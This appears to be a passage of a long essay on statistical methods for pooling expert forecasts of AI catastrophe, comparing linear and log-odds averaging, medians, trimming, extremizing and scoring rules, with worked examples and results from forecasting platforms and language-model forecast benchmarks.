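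Averaging can lose independence even when all the experts agree on it. Suppose two experts both think that two dangers are independent, but one gives each danger a 10% chance and the other gives each 50%. Their probabilities that both dangers strike are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. Their average for each danger alone is 30%, and multiplying 30% by 30% gives only 9%. Kyburg and Pittarelli, who illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, count it against averaging. But if one of the two experts is right, 13% is the correct figure, because one danger striking would be evidence for the expert who gave the higher probabilities.

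### Why the average is underconfident

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. The average is generally underconfident, meaning it stays too close to the base rate, which is how often such events happen overall.

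For example, suppose an event happens half the time and two calibrated forecasters have independent evidence about it. If both say 80%, the average is also 80%, but Tammet and colleagues calculate that the true probability is 94%. By the same reasoning, it is about 6% if both say 20%. The average leaves out the extra confidence that their agreement justifies.

Disagreement makes the problem worse. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that the pool's underconfidence equals twice the expected disagreement between the forecasts. (Disagreement also has a benefit, since for a given level of individual accuracy a more varied group produces a more accurate average.)

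Correcting for underconfidence requires a base rate, and nobody has one for AI catastrophe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a version of the linear pool that multiplies the average's distance from a starting probability by a constant factor. With a factor of 1.5 and a starting probability of 1%, the panel's average rises from 12.2% to 17.8%. With a starting probability of 20%, it falls to 8.3%. The direction of the correction therefore depends on the starting probability, and the experts probably disagree about that as much as they do about the forecast itself.

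*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. This would reduce the panel's figure to 3.7%, almost entirely by removing the 50% forecast. Trimming makes sense if outliers are usually mistaken, but it discards the forecast that matters most if the dissenter is right.

The experts may not be calibrated. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasters are overconfident, because it makes the combined forecast less confident. Someone who says 0.01% and someone who says 50% about the same event can't both have good grounds for their confidence, so some of the experts may be overconfident.

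### What a Bayesian would conclude

A Bayesian analyst would treat each expert's forecast as evidence, starting with a prior probability of catastrophe and updating it according to how likely these forecasts would be if a catastrophe were coming and if it were not. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, proved that under certain assumptions this method yields a weighted average of the forecasts, called the linear pool, only if the experts always agree or one expert gets all the weight.

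They define an expert as someone who started with the same beliefs as the analyst and has since learned more. An analyst who hears only one such expert should adopt that expert's probability. Suppose expert 1 says 10%. The analyst now believes 10%, and must expect to believe 10% on average after hearing expert 2, since anyone who expects to revise a probability upward should raise it now. If the final belief will be a weighted average of the two forecasts, expert 2's forecast must also be 10% on average. The same argument works with the experts swapped, so each forecast must be the expected value of the other, which is possible only if the two are always equal.

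A linear formula can be correct if it accounts for the prior. In some circumstances, the right answer is the sum of the two forecasts minus the prior, because both forecasts already include the prior and it should be counted only once. With a prior of 1% and forecasts of 5% and 10%, the answer is 14%, which is higher than either forecast, so no average could produce it.

The linear pool differs most from the Bayesian answer when an expert has conclusive evidence. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, point out that if one expert reports zero after learning something that rules the event out, a Bayesian analyst with the same prior should also go to zero. The linear pool stays above zero as long as any other expert's probability is above zero. They also show that the linear pool fails to match the Bayesian answer even when every expert reports a complete set of probabilities.

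Several statisticians who commented on the 1995 paper thought its definition of an expert was too narrow. Simon French objected that it makes the analyst and the expert clones, whereas the most useful combinations bring together different views of the world, such as Keynesian and monetarist forecasts of the economy. McConway doubted that such experts exist in practice. Dawid and Mortera replied that an analyst can first recalibrate the forecasts, by replacing each one with the probability the analyst would adopt after hearing it alone, and then apply the theory. Recalibrating forecasts of AI catastrophe is hard because there are no past catastrophes to compare them with.

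How much the proof counts against the panel's 12.2% therefore depends on why the panel's members disagree. If they share a starting point but have seen different evidence, averaging their conclusions discards much of what they know, and the analyst should ask for the evidence instead. If they hold rival views of how AI will develop, the proof doesn't apply, and giving each view a one in five chance of being right yields 12.2%. The lasting disagreement in the tournament suggests rival views.

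## Averaging the log odds

The 12.2% figure is defensible if the panel's members hold rival views of AI. If they have instead studied much the same evidence and each made a rough estimate of the same risk, the log-odds pool, which gives about 1%, is easier to defend.

To calculate it, an analyst converts each probability to odds, raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight, and multiplies the results. With odds o₁ to oₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the pooled odds are

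O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

and the pooled probability is O/(1 + O). With equal weights, O is the geometric mean of the odds.

The analyst can also work directly with probabilities. Let G be the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities of catastrophe, and H the weighted geometric mean of their probabilities of no catastrophe. G and H add up to less than 1 unless all the experts agree, so the analyst divides by their sum:

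P = G/(G + H)

The two versions agree because G/H equals O.

For the panel of five, the log odds are −4.00, −3.00, −2.00, −0.95 and 0. Their average is −1.99, which means odds of about 1 to 98, or a probability of 1.0%. In the other version, G is 0.87% and H is 85.05%, so G/(G + H) is also 1.0%.

The changes to the panel that moved the linear pool most are not the ones that move the log-odds pool most:

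| Change to the panel | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% becomes one in a billion | 12.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% becomes 5% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| 50% becomes 25% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 20.2% | 1.6% |

If one of five experts changes their estimate from 0.01% to one in a billion, that expert's base-10 log odds fall by five. The average falls by one, so the pooled odds fall tenfold.

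### Evidence before or after pooling

The main theoretical argument for the log-odds pool is that it is externally Bayesian, which means that when all the experts receive the same evidence and agree on its strength, the analyst gets the same result by pooling before or after the update. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits Madansky with introducing the term in 1964.

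Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) and another at 10% (1 to 9). Both then see evidence that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise.

If the analyst pools first, the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. Multiplying those odds by ten gives about 1 to 3, or 25.1%. If the experts update first, their odds become 10 to 99 and 10 to 9, or probabilities of 9.2% and 52.6%. The geometric mean of those odds is again about 1 to 3, or 25.1%.

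The linear pool fails this test, as it did for the panel of five. Pooling first gives 5.5%, which the evidence raises to 36.8%. Updating first gives 9.2% and 52.6%, which average to 30.9%.

The log-odds pool passes because its weights add up to 1. If the evidence multiplies both experts' odds by 10, it multiplies the pooled odds by 10^w₁ × 10^w₂ = 10^(w₁ + w₂) = 10. If each expert had a weight of 1, the evidence would multiply the pooled odds by 100, and the analyst would be counting it twice.

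This has practical advantages. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) cites Raiffa's observation that when the order of pooling and updating matters, people can try to gain influence by insisting on pooling before the result of an experiment is known. In the example above, someone who wanted a high figure from the linear pool would demand that the analyst pool first. With an externally Bayesian rule, nobody gains by insisting on an order, and the experts needn't meet again each time new data arrive.

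The experts must agree on what the evidence means, however. If the first expert thinks the news is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, and the second thinks it is irrelevant, there is no single update to apply to the pool. If each expert updates before pooling, the pooled odds are multiplied by the geometric mean of 10 and 1, or about 3.2. Such disagreements are common on AI risk because people can read the same result as a warning sign or as evidence that safety testing works.

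### Genest's theorem

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain conditions the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. The logarithmic pool extends log odds averaging to whole distributions. At each possible value of an unknown quantity, the analyst takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' densities, then rescales the results so that the total probability is 1. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

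According to Faria and Smith, the theorem requires the unknown quantity to be continuous, as a yearly hazard is. Apart from the rescaling, the pooled density at any value can depend only on the experts' densities at that value, and the same formula must apply at every value. Faria and Smith call this second condition strong and rather arbitrary. The theorem also excludes rules that adopt one expert's opinion.

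The 1986 theorem by Genest and colleagues also covers many discrete cases, but it requires that the possibilities divide into at least four groups with positive probability. A yes/no question about catastrophe has only two possibilities, and for such a question other rules, including the median, also pass the test. The panel's median is 1%. Evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by ten raises it to 9.2% whether we take the median before or after updating, because the same member stays in the middle.

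For yes/no questions, external Bayesianity alone doesn't show that a panel should average log odds. A theorem that singles out this method needs further assumptions. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, describe a proof by Bordley that adds several, including that the sources don't interact. The median violates this assumption, since the effect of one person's answer depends on the others' answers.

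External Bayesianity with fixed weights may also be the wrong goal. Faria and Smith cite Lindley's objection that it is perverse to fix the weights in advance when later evidence may show who forecasts better. The linear pool's failure above also comes from fixing the weights. If exactly one of the two experts is right, the evidence should raise the weight of the one who said 10% from 50% to about 64%, and the linear pool then gives 36.8% whether the analyst pools or updates first.

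### Whether a very low forecast deserves more influence

Advocates of averaging log odds also argue that the linear pool loses information from well-informed sceptics. Suppose an outsider with little information puts a risk at 10%, while an insider with privileged information puts it at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The insider must have learned something quite different in the two cases, but the linear pool is about 5% in both. The log-odds pool is 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

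The outsider's estimate dominates the linear pool even if the insider gets nine-tenths of the weight. The pool is then 1.1% in the first case and 1.0% in the second, because the outsider's 10% contributes one percentage point. With the same weights, the log-odds pool gives 0.16% and 0.02%. But if the insider knows everything the outsider knows and more, the analyst should adopt the insider's figure, and both pools are too high.

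Mennen replies in *Average probabilities, not log odds* that an extreme number need not rest on strong evidence, as in the example of the 20 coin flips. An analyst who sees only a forecast of 0.01% can't tell whether the forecaster studied a model's safeguards for a year or chose the number because extinctions are rare.

Mennen also argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. Suppose expert 1 says either 1% or 3%, and expert 2 says either 0.01% or one in a billion. If expert 1 may be right, the difference between expert 1's two estimates should matter much more to a decision-maker than the difference between expert 2's, because it could triple a substantial risk. Yet when log odds are averaged, moving expert 1 from 1% to 3% less than doubles the pooled probability, while moving expert 2 from the higher estimate to the lower one reduces it about 300-fold.

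Both sides have a point, because the insider example assumes that the expert with the low forecast has the best information, while Mennen's example leaves open whether the expert with the high forecast does. Averaging the log odds is attractive when the analyst has checked the reasons behind the lowest forecasts and found them good, but it is a poor default when the analyst has only the numbers.

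### Vetoes and careless numbers

The log-odds pool can let a project through because one member is very confident it is safe, whereas the linear pool can stop a project because one member is very worried. If a regulator's limit is 0.5%, the panel's log-odds pool of 1.0% would halt the project. But if the member who said 0.01% had said 1 in 400,000, the pool would fall below the limit with the other four estimates unchanged.

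An estimate extremely close to 100% also has a large effect. If the member who said 50% had instead put the chance of *avoiding* catastrophe at one in a billion, the log-odds pool would be 39%.

Mennen stresses that one unreliable source can move an average of log odds by any amount. The danger is greatest in small panels, because in a large group the source has to be very extreme to have much effect. If 99 people say 1% and one says one in a billion, the pooled probability is still 0.85%. To lower it to 0.5%, that one person would have to say roughly one in 10³².

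A single answer of exactly 0% still sets the pool to zero, however large the group is. If another expert says 100%, the pool is undefined. Allard and colleagues call this a deadlock and suggest keeping all probabilities within limits such as 0.1% and 99.9%. Those limits may be harmless for mapping rock types, but they would raise the panel's lowest forecast tenfold and the pooled probability from 1.0% to 1.6%.

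Baccelli and Stewart defend the veto for cases where a zero reflects conclusive evidence. In their model, the experts start with the same probabilities for a set of detailed scenarios, and each then learns something true that rules some scenarios out.

They give an example with four equally likely scenarios. One expert rules out the fourth and gives 1/3 to each of the others. A second rules out the second and third and gives 1/2 each to the first and fourth. The experts therefore give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2 that the first or third scenario is true. But only the first scenario is consistent with both experts' evidence, so the right answer is 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each scenario and rescaling gives the same answer, while the linear pool gives 58%.

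Baccelli and Stewart prove that this always works in their model. Among the scenarios that nobody has ruled out, each expert's probabilities keep their original proportions. Taking the geometric mean preserves those proportions and removes the other scenarios, for any nonzero weights on the experts that add up to 1.

A zero on an AI panel is different, because no observation has yet ruled out an AI catastrophe. The theorem can't support the panel's 1.0% either, since it requires complete probabilities over detailed scenarios. If "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" were the only two scenarios, each expert in the model would have learned either nothing or the answer, so they couldn't disagree the way the panel does.

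### Dividing catastrophe into kinds

The pooled probability of catastrophe can also depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. With more than two outcomes, the usual extension of the log-odds pool is geometric pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Rescaling prevents totals that fall short of 100%, as in the earlier example of A, B and C, but it makes each outcome's probability depend on the whole list.

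Suppose three experts each put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 12%, and a regulator asks them to divide it among three kinds, counting only the first catastrophe:

| | Loss of control | Engineered pandemic | AI-triggered war | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 88% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 88% |
| Expert 3 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 88% |
| Linear pool | 4% | 4% | 4% | 88% |
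| Geometric pool | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 93.2% |

The three experts agree that the total probability of catastrophe is 12%, but geometric pooling gives 6.8%. For each kind of catastrophe, the geometric mean of their probabilities (10%, 1% and 1%) is only 2.15%, compared with an ordinary average of 4%. All three give an 88% probability of no catastrophe, so that figure stays at 88% until the pooled values are rescaled to sum to 100%. Pooling each kind as a separate yes/no question and adding the results gives a total of 6.6%.

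Dividing the safe outcomes has the opposite effect. If the experts keep catastrophe as one outcome but split the other 88% among three safe futures, and each expert gives 80% to a different future and 4% to each of the other two, geometric pooling raises the probability of catastrophe to 27%. Whoever writes the list of outcomes can therefore make the pooled probability 6.8%, 12% or 27% without changing any expert's view of the total risk.

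Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this kind of influence agenda manipulation. They note that the linear pool is immune to it, so a chairperson can't change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. But they doubt that the group's probability of a combined event such as "snow or wind" should depend only on people's views on the combination, since their separate views on snow and wind may also be relevant.

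That could apply to AI. The group has reason to lower the total if expert 1 gives pandemics only 1% because of good evidence that safeguards will stop them, and the other experts have equally good evidence against the dangers they rate low. If the low numbers only reflect which danger each expert has thought about most, 12% is the better answer. A regulator who needs the total should ask for it directly and settle the list of outcomes before seeing any forecasts.

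### When averaging log odds is right

Elkin and Pettigrew write in *Opinion Pooling* that no one strategy works for every occasion. The case for averaging log odds depends largely on whether the experts have the same evidence. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for opinions based on shared information. For opinions based on private information, they recommend multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities instead of averaging them.

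For example, suppose two experts start at 1% and both rise to 9.2% after seeing evidence that favours catastrophe by ten to one. The log-odds pool and the linear pool both give 9.2%, which is correct if the experts saw the same evidence. If they saw independent pieces of evidence, the combined evidence favours catastrophe by a hundred to one, and the correct answer is about 50%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg show how much private evidence geometric pooling can lose. In the earlier example of two people who see 70 and 30 heads in separate sets of 100 tosses, suppose they start with the same beliefs about the coin's bias. If they pool their probabilities for each possible bias geometrically, they get the same result as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, instead of 100 in 200. The proportion of heads is right, but the result reflects only half the evidence, and with 50 people it would reflect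 only a fiftieth.

Multiplying the probabilities without taking a root restores the lost evidence, but it can count the same evidence repeatedly when people pool more than once. In another example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, one person tosses heads and then tails, another tosses tails twice, and they pool after each round. Multiplication counts the first round again in the second, so they end up as if they had seen two heads in six tosses instead of one in four. AI experts often read one another's forecasts, so multiplying theirs would probably count a lot of evidence more than once.

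Pettigrew and Weisberg also think Baccelli and Stewart's theorem gives geometric pooling only limited support. Harmonic pooling also gives the correct answer in that model. If the experts started with different beliefs, geometric pooling combines those initial beliefs along with the evidence, which an analyst may not want. And an expert who reports a complete set of probabilities reveals which scenarios the evidence rules out, so it would be easier to ask for the evidence. They conclude that geometric pooling is "a mixed bag".

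However, shared evidence alone doesn't explain why the experts differ. A commenter on Mennen's essay offers one possible explanation, which is that each forecaster's log odds are the correct log odds plus a random error, as likely to be upward as downward. Suppose the correct probability is 1%, and half the forecasters overstate the odds tenfold, giving 9.2%, while the other half understate them tenfold, giving 0.1%. The log-odds pool recovers the correct 1%. The linear pool gives 4.6%, and adding more forecasters of the same kind doesn't correct this error.

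Mennen points out that even in this model, an analyst with a single forecast shouldn't adopt it unchanged. If one forecaster says 1% and the correct figure is equally likely to be 9.2% or 0.1%, the analyst should use 4.6%. The commenter concedes this but notes that averaging log odds converges on the right answer as the number of forecasters grows.

Five forecasters are too few for this to happen when they disagree as much as the panel does. The standard deviation of the panel's log odds is about 1.6 units, so their average is uncertain by about 0.7 units (1.6 divided by the square root of five). That is a factor of five in the odds. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the analyst has no other view of the risk, averaging the probability over that uncertainty gives about 3%. So even if this account of the experts is right, the log-odds pool's 1.0% is about three times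 too low.

Allard and colleagues compare the linear pool to choosing one of several populations at random and then drawing from it. They object that geologists usually want to combine partial information about a single object. For AI risk, the populations correspond to rival theories, only one of which is right. Averaging the theories' log odds may give a probability that none of them supports. If one theory implies 0.01% and another 50%, the log-odds pool is about 1%.

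An analyst who can't tell which account is true can give each a probability. Someone who is 90% sure that the panel's disagreement is random error and 10% sure that one member has the right theory should use 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 12.2%, or about 4%.

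## What forecasting records show about the rules

The theoretical case for each rule depends on why the experts disagree, which analysts seldom know. Analysts can also test each rule on old forecasts of questions that now have answers. In most of these tests, the log-odds pool has done slightly better than the linear pool, but hardly any of the questions had probabilities as low as those on the panel of five.

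### How to score a forecast

The Brier score of a yes/no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. A forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Its logarithmic scores are 0.22 and 1.61. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. Both scores are proper, which means forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

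Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but a logarithmic score has no upper limit. A person who gave 0.01% to something that then happened would get a logarithmic score of 9.2, and a person who gave it zero would get an infinite one.

Each score also has a pooling rule that suits it. Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and an analyst adopts one of the two at random. Switching to the linear pool, 30%, improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other number guarantees as much. For the logarithmic score, the log-odds pool, 25%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.11. So an analyst who considers confusing 0.01% with 1% a serious mistake has some reason to prefer both the logarithmic score and the log-odds pool.

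### Tests on human forecasters

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested their rule on predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The rule, which averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a single factor, beat several widely used alternatives. Even without the factor, averaging the log odds gave better Brier scores than averaging the probabilities or taking their median.

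*Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) found almost no difference in accuracy between the linear and log-odds pools. Ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, answered 100 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each. They picked the likelier answer and gave it a probability of at least 50%. Before any discussion, the linear pool scored 0.219 and the log-odds pool 0.215 when converted to Brier scores, where lower is better. Individuals averaged 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

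That experiment could hardly have distinguished between the rules, because they give similar results for middling probabilities. If four people say 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the linear pool is 75% and the log-odds pool is 77%. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* reports a contrary result, in which the arithmetic mean of the probabilities beat the geometric mean in random groups of any size, and also beat a family of averages of the odds.

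A larger comparison used 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts. The typical question had 78 forecasters. The comparison scored each rule twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts:

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Logarithmic, equal weights | Logarithmic, recent forecasts count more |
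|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

The log-odds pool scored better than the other two rules throughout, but the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of rule. With equal weights, switching from the linear pool to the log-odds pool lowered the Brier score by 0.008. Keeping the linear pool but giving recent forecasts more weight lowered it by 0.016. Even the worst rule with recency weights did better than the best rule without them. This supports the earlier warning against mixing AI forecasts from 2022 with ones from 2026.

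### Pools of AI forecasters

Language models now produce enough forecasts to test pooling on a larger scale. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores predictions of real events once the answers are known. It arranged the models in 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions in common, and checked whether two weaker models could together match the best model in their group. There were 1,121 such pairs.

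| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs within 5% of its Brier score | Pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, neither rule clearly won. Learning the weights from half the questions and testing them on the other half helped much more, especially for the linear pool. The learned weights needn't add up to 1, so they can also correct a pair whose forecasts run too high or too low. Adding models did little. Linear pools of two models succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, pools of three in 12, and pools of four or five in 11.

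Peng and colleagues also describe work by Aitchison and colleagues, who found that the strongest models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a weaker but different model may add more to a pool than another strong one. An analyst assembling a panel on AI risk might likewise think that a competent outsider could add more than another leading expert.

However, an analyst can only learn weights from resolved questions, and there are none about AI catastrophe. The analyst could fit the weights to questions about AI progress instead, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to views of the long-term risks. Weights learned that way might favor forecasters who are good at a different task.

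### Medians, trimming and clipping

The median is the simplest protection against a careless or dishonest answer. The panel's median is 1%, and it stays at 1% if the highest estimate rises from 50% to 99% or the lowest falls from 0.01% to zero.

The tournament's organisers reported medians, which are less sensitive to extreme answers than the linear and log-odds pools. At least one of the 89 superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 10% or more. That answer alone would raise the linear pool to at least 0.11%, over a thousand times the group's median of 0.0001%. In the forecasts for 2100, several participants answered exactly zero, and any one of those answers would pull the log-odds pool down to zero.

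But on a small panel the median can jump when someone leaves. If the member who said 50% drops out, averaging the two middle answers, as is usual, gives a median of 0.55%. If the member who said 0.01% drops out instead, the median is 5.5%.

The median can also hide a model that implies a high risk. A researcher fitted many statistical distributions to data on deaths in past wars to estimate the yearly probability that a war causes human extinction. Among the 100 best-fitting distributions, the median probability was about 6 in 100 trillion and the mean was 0.13%, some 20 billion times higher. The researcher preferred the median because low results have almost no effect on the mean. A critic replied that the distributions are competing hypotheses that can hardly be distinguished using the data, so the argument for the linear pool applies. The researcher could reasonably answer that outlying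 distributions deserve less weight.

In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, estimated the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Its 11 members gave answers from 3% to 91.5%. The group trimmed the highest and lowest, averaged the log odds of the other nine and got 25%. The same method gave 14% for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining.

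Clipping keeps every forecaster but moves answers beyond some limit back to it. Samotsvety's forecasts of nuclear war show how these devices compare when answers span orders of magnitude. Asked for the probability that a nuclear weapon would hit London in a particular month, seven members gave 1%, 0.13%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.056%, 0.014% and 0.000001%. The pooled answers are:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
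| Linear pool | 0.20% |
| Median | 0.10% |
| Log-odds pool, raising answers below 0.01% to 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Log-odds pool without the highest and lowest answers | 0.066% |
| Log-odds pool of all seven | 0.020% |

A single answer of 1 in 100 million lowers the full log-odds pool to less than a third of the trimmed pool. Clipping suits a panel whose members can't reliably distinguish between probabilities below the limit, while trimming suits a larger group in which a few answers are probably mistakes.

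Trimming the highest and lowest answers from the panel of five leaves the log-odds pool at 1.0%, because those two answers are about equally far from the average on the log-odds scale.

### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes a pooled probability away from 50% by multiplying its log odds by a factor above one. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the need for extremizing to two distortions.

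Random errors pull the average forecast toward 50% when probabilities are near 0% or 100%. A forecaster whose best estimate should be 98% can err upward by only two points but downward by many more, so errors lower the average. For very small probabilities, they raise it. This affects the linear pool but not the median or, arguably, the log-odds pool.

The other distortion affects all three. Sensible forecasters know they have seen only part of the evidence, so they give cautious probabilities. If they have seen different parts, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them expressed. In the earlier example, two forecasters with separate evidence both say 80% and the right answer is 94%, so the correct factor is two.

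The right factor depends on how the forecasters treat their own evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that if two forecasters with separate evidence each exaggerate it by doubling their log odds, the plain log-odds pool is correct. If they exaggerate more than that, an analyst should move the pool toward 50%.

Shared evidence also removes the need for extremizing. Seaver tried factors from 1 to 10 on the students' initial answers and got the best score at 1, meaning no extremizing, which suggests that group members had little separate information. When all four members of a group had picked the same answer, hearing from one another made 58% of their individual probabilities more extreme, and the groups' pooled forecasts became less well calibrated.

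In the data of Satopää and colleagues, the best factor lay somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. That range may be tolerable for a forecast of 70%, which becomes anything from 73% to 97%. For a pooled 1%, it is enormous:

| Factor | Origin | What 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | Low end of the range for geopolitical questions | 0.48% |
| 1.5 | Fitted to Metaculus questions in hindsight | 0.10% |
| 1.73 | Theoretical value for large groups | 0.035% |
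| 2.5 | Tried on Metaculus questions | 0.001% |
| 3.92 | High end of the range for geopolitical questions | 0.0000015% |

The theoretical value comes from Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who looked for the factor with the best worst-case performance when each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before. For five forecasters it is about 1.5. Their theorem concerns estimates of a quantity, such as a price, so applying it to log odds is an analogy.

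On Metaculus, extremizing by the factor of 2.5 with recency weights left the Brier score almost unchanged (0.115 compared with 0.116) and worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. A factor of about 1.5 improved both scores, but it was chosen by trying several values on the same questions. Metaculus forecasters were markedly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor that suits their old forecasts may be too large for new ones. In a fairer test, which fitted the factor for each question to the previous 100 questions, the extremized and plain pools performed almost identically over roughly the last 200 questions.

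Some groups need the opposite correction. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* describes a system that combined human and machine forecasts and adjusted them for overconfidence in a competition with 1,085 users and 398 problems.

The starting point matters as much as the factor. Ordinary extremizing moves the pooled probability away from 50%, which makes sense if a person with no evidence would say 50%. Only 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved as "yes", and moving away from 36% instead lowered the Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106, although forecasters could not have known that figure in advance. For AI catastrophe, a factor of 1.5 turns a pooled 1% into 0.10% if the starting point is 50%, 0.30% if it is 10%, and 3.1% if it is 0.1%. As with the corrected linear pool, the starting point determines whether the estimate rises or falls.

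Extremizing is hard to justify for the panel because AI experts read much of the same evidence and have no track record of forecasting catastrophes that could show whether they are underconfident.

### Whether the records apply to rare catastrophes

The Metaculus comparison used forecasts from 1% to 99%, and two of the panel's five answers fall outside that range. When forecasts all lie between 10% and 90%, the linear and log-odds pools usually differ by less than three percentage points, but the panel's two pools differ by 11. The finding that weights matter more than the rule comes from questions on which the rules gave similar results, and it may not hold when the results differ more.

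The questions also resolved quickly. The ForecastBench forecasts were made between July 2024 and June 2026, and all of their questions had resolved by September 2026. Forecasters can learn from regular feedback on such questions, but nobody has had feedback on forecasts for 2100.

A more basic difficulty is that the Brier score hardly registers the difference between one small probability and another. Suppose one forecaster always says 0.1% and another always says 0.001%. If the event doesn't happen, their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0000000001, and a table with three decimal places would show zero for both. Suppose they answer 3,000 similar questions and the event happens in three, as the forecaster who said 0.1% would expect:

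| Average score | Always says 0.1% | Always says 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.000999 | 0.001000 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0079 | 0.0115 |

The second forecaster was wrong by a factor of 100, but their Brier score is only a tenth of a percent worse. Their logarithmic score is 46% worse, which at least makes the mistake visible. Counting how often each forecaster is on the right side of 50% would not distinguish them, because both are always on the same side.

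No score can make up for a shortage of cases, though. If the true probability is 0.1%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no events in 3,000 independent questions. If it is 0.001%, there is about a 3% chance of seeing any. So roughly 3,000 resolved questions would distinguish the two probabilities with reasonable confidence, while 100 would probably produce no events in either case. A researcher could assemble 3,000 questions on a topic such as whether particular banks will fail next month, but good forecasts of bank failures wouldn't establish that the same people can estimate the risk of AI catastrophe.

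The choice of score can also determine an experiment's result. Seaver recounts a 1970s disagreement over whether structured discussion improves a group's judgments. Gustafson and colleagues measured errors in likelihood ratios (how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than another) and found an improvement. Fischer applied a logarithmic score to probabilities and found virtually no effect, arguing that large differences in ratios can become small differences in probability near the ends of the scale. Seaver's experiment left out percentage questions whose true answers were very high or very low, because people's estimates for those are usually badly biased.

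Small probabilities are as hard to elicit as they are to score. A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that asking for percentages may anchor people to numbers between 1 and 99, while asking for odds of one in many millions may anchor them to tiny numbers. If so, the answer format could partly explain some experts' high estimates of AI extinction. The experiment that found a large shift in the median tested only the public, so this remains a conjecture about experts.

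If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast. A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore give extinction the lowest probability the website allows, because every scored outcome is one in which it didn't happen. Even a proper scoring rule, which normally rewards forecasters for reporting their true probabilities, stops doing so when one of the outcomes can't be scored.

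It would take far fewer cases to tell the panel's two pooled figures, 1% and 12.2%, apart than to tell 0.1% from 0.001%. If 25 independent dangers had each drawn forecasts like the panel's, and none had come about, the record would favour 1% over 12.2% by about 20 to 1. The useful questions would be ones that resolve within a few years and on which well-informed people's probabilities differ by factors of a thousand, such as whether a particular dam will fail or a new virus will spread worldwide. The published comparisons mostly average over questions on which forecasters roughly agreed. Scoring the rules only on the questions with the widest disagreement would be more informative about the panel, even if it left a much smaller sample.

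## Pooling full distributions instead of single numbers

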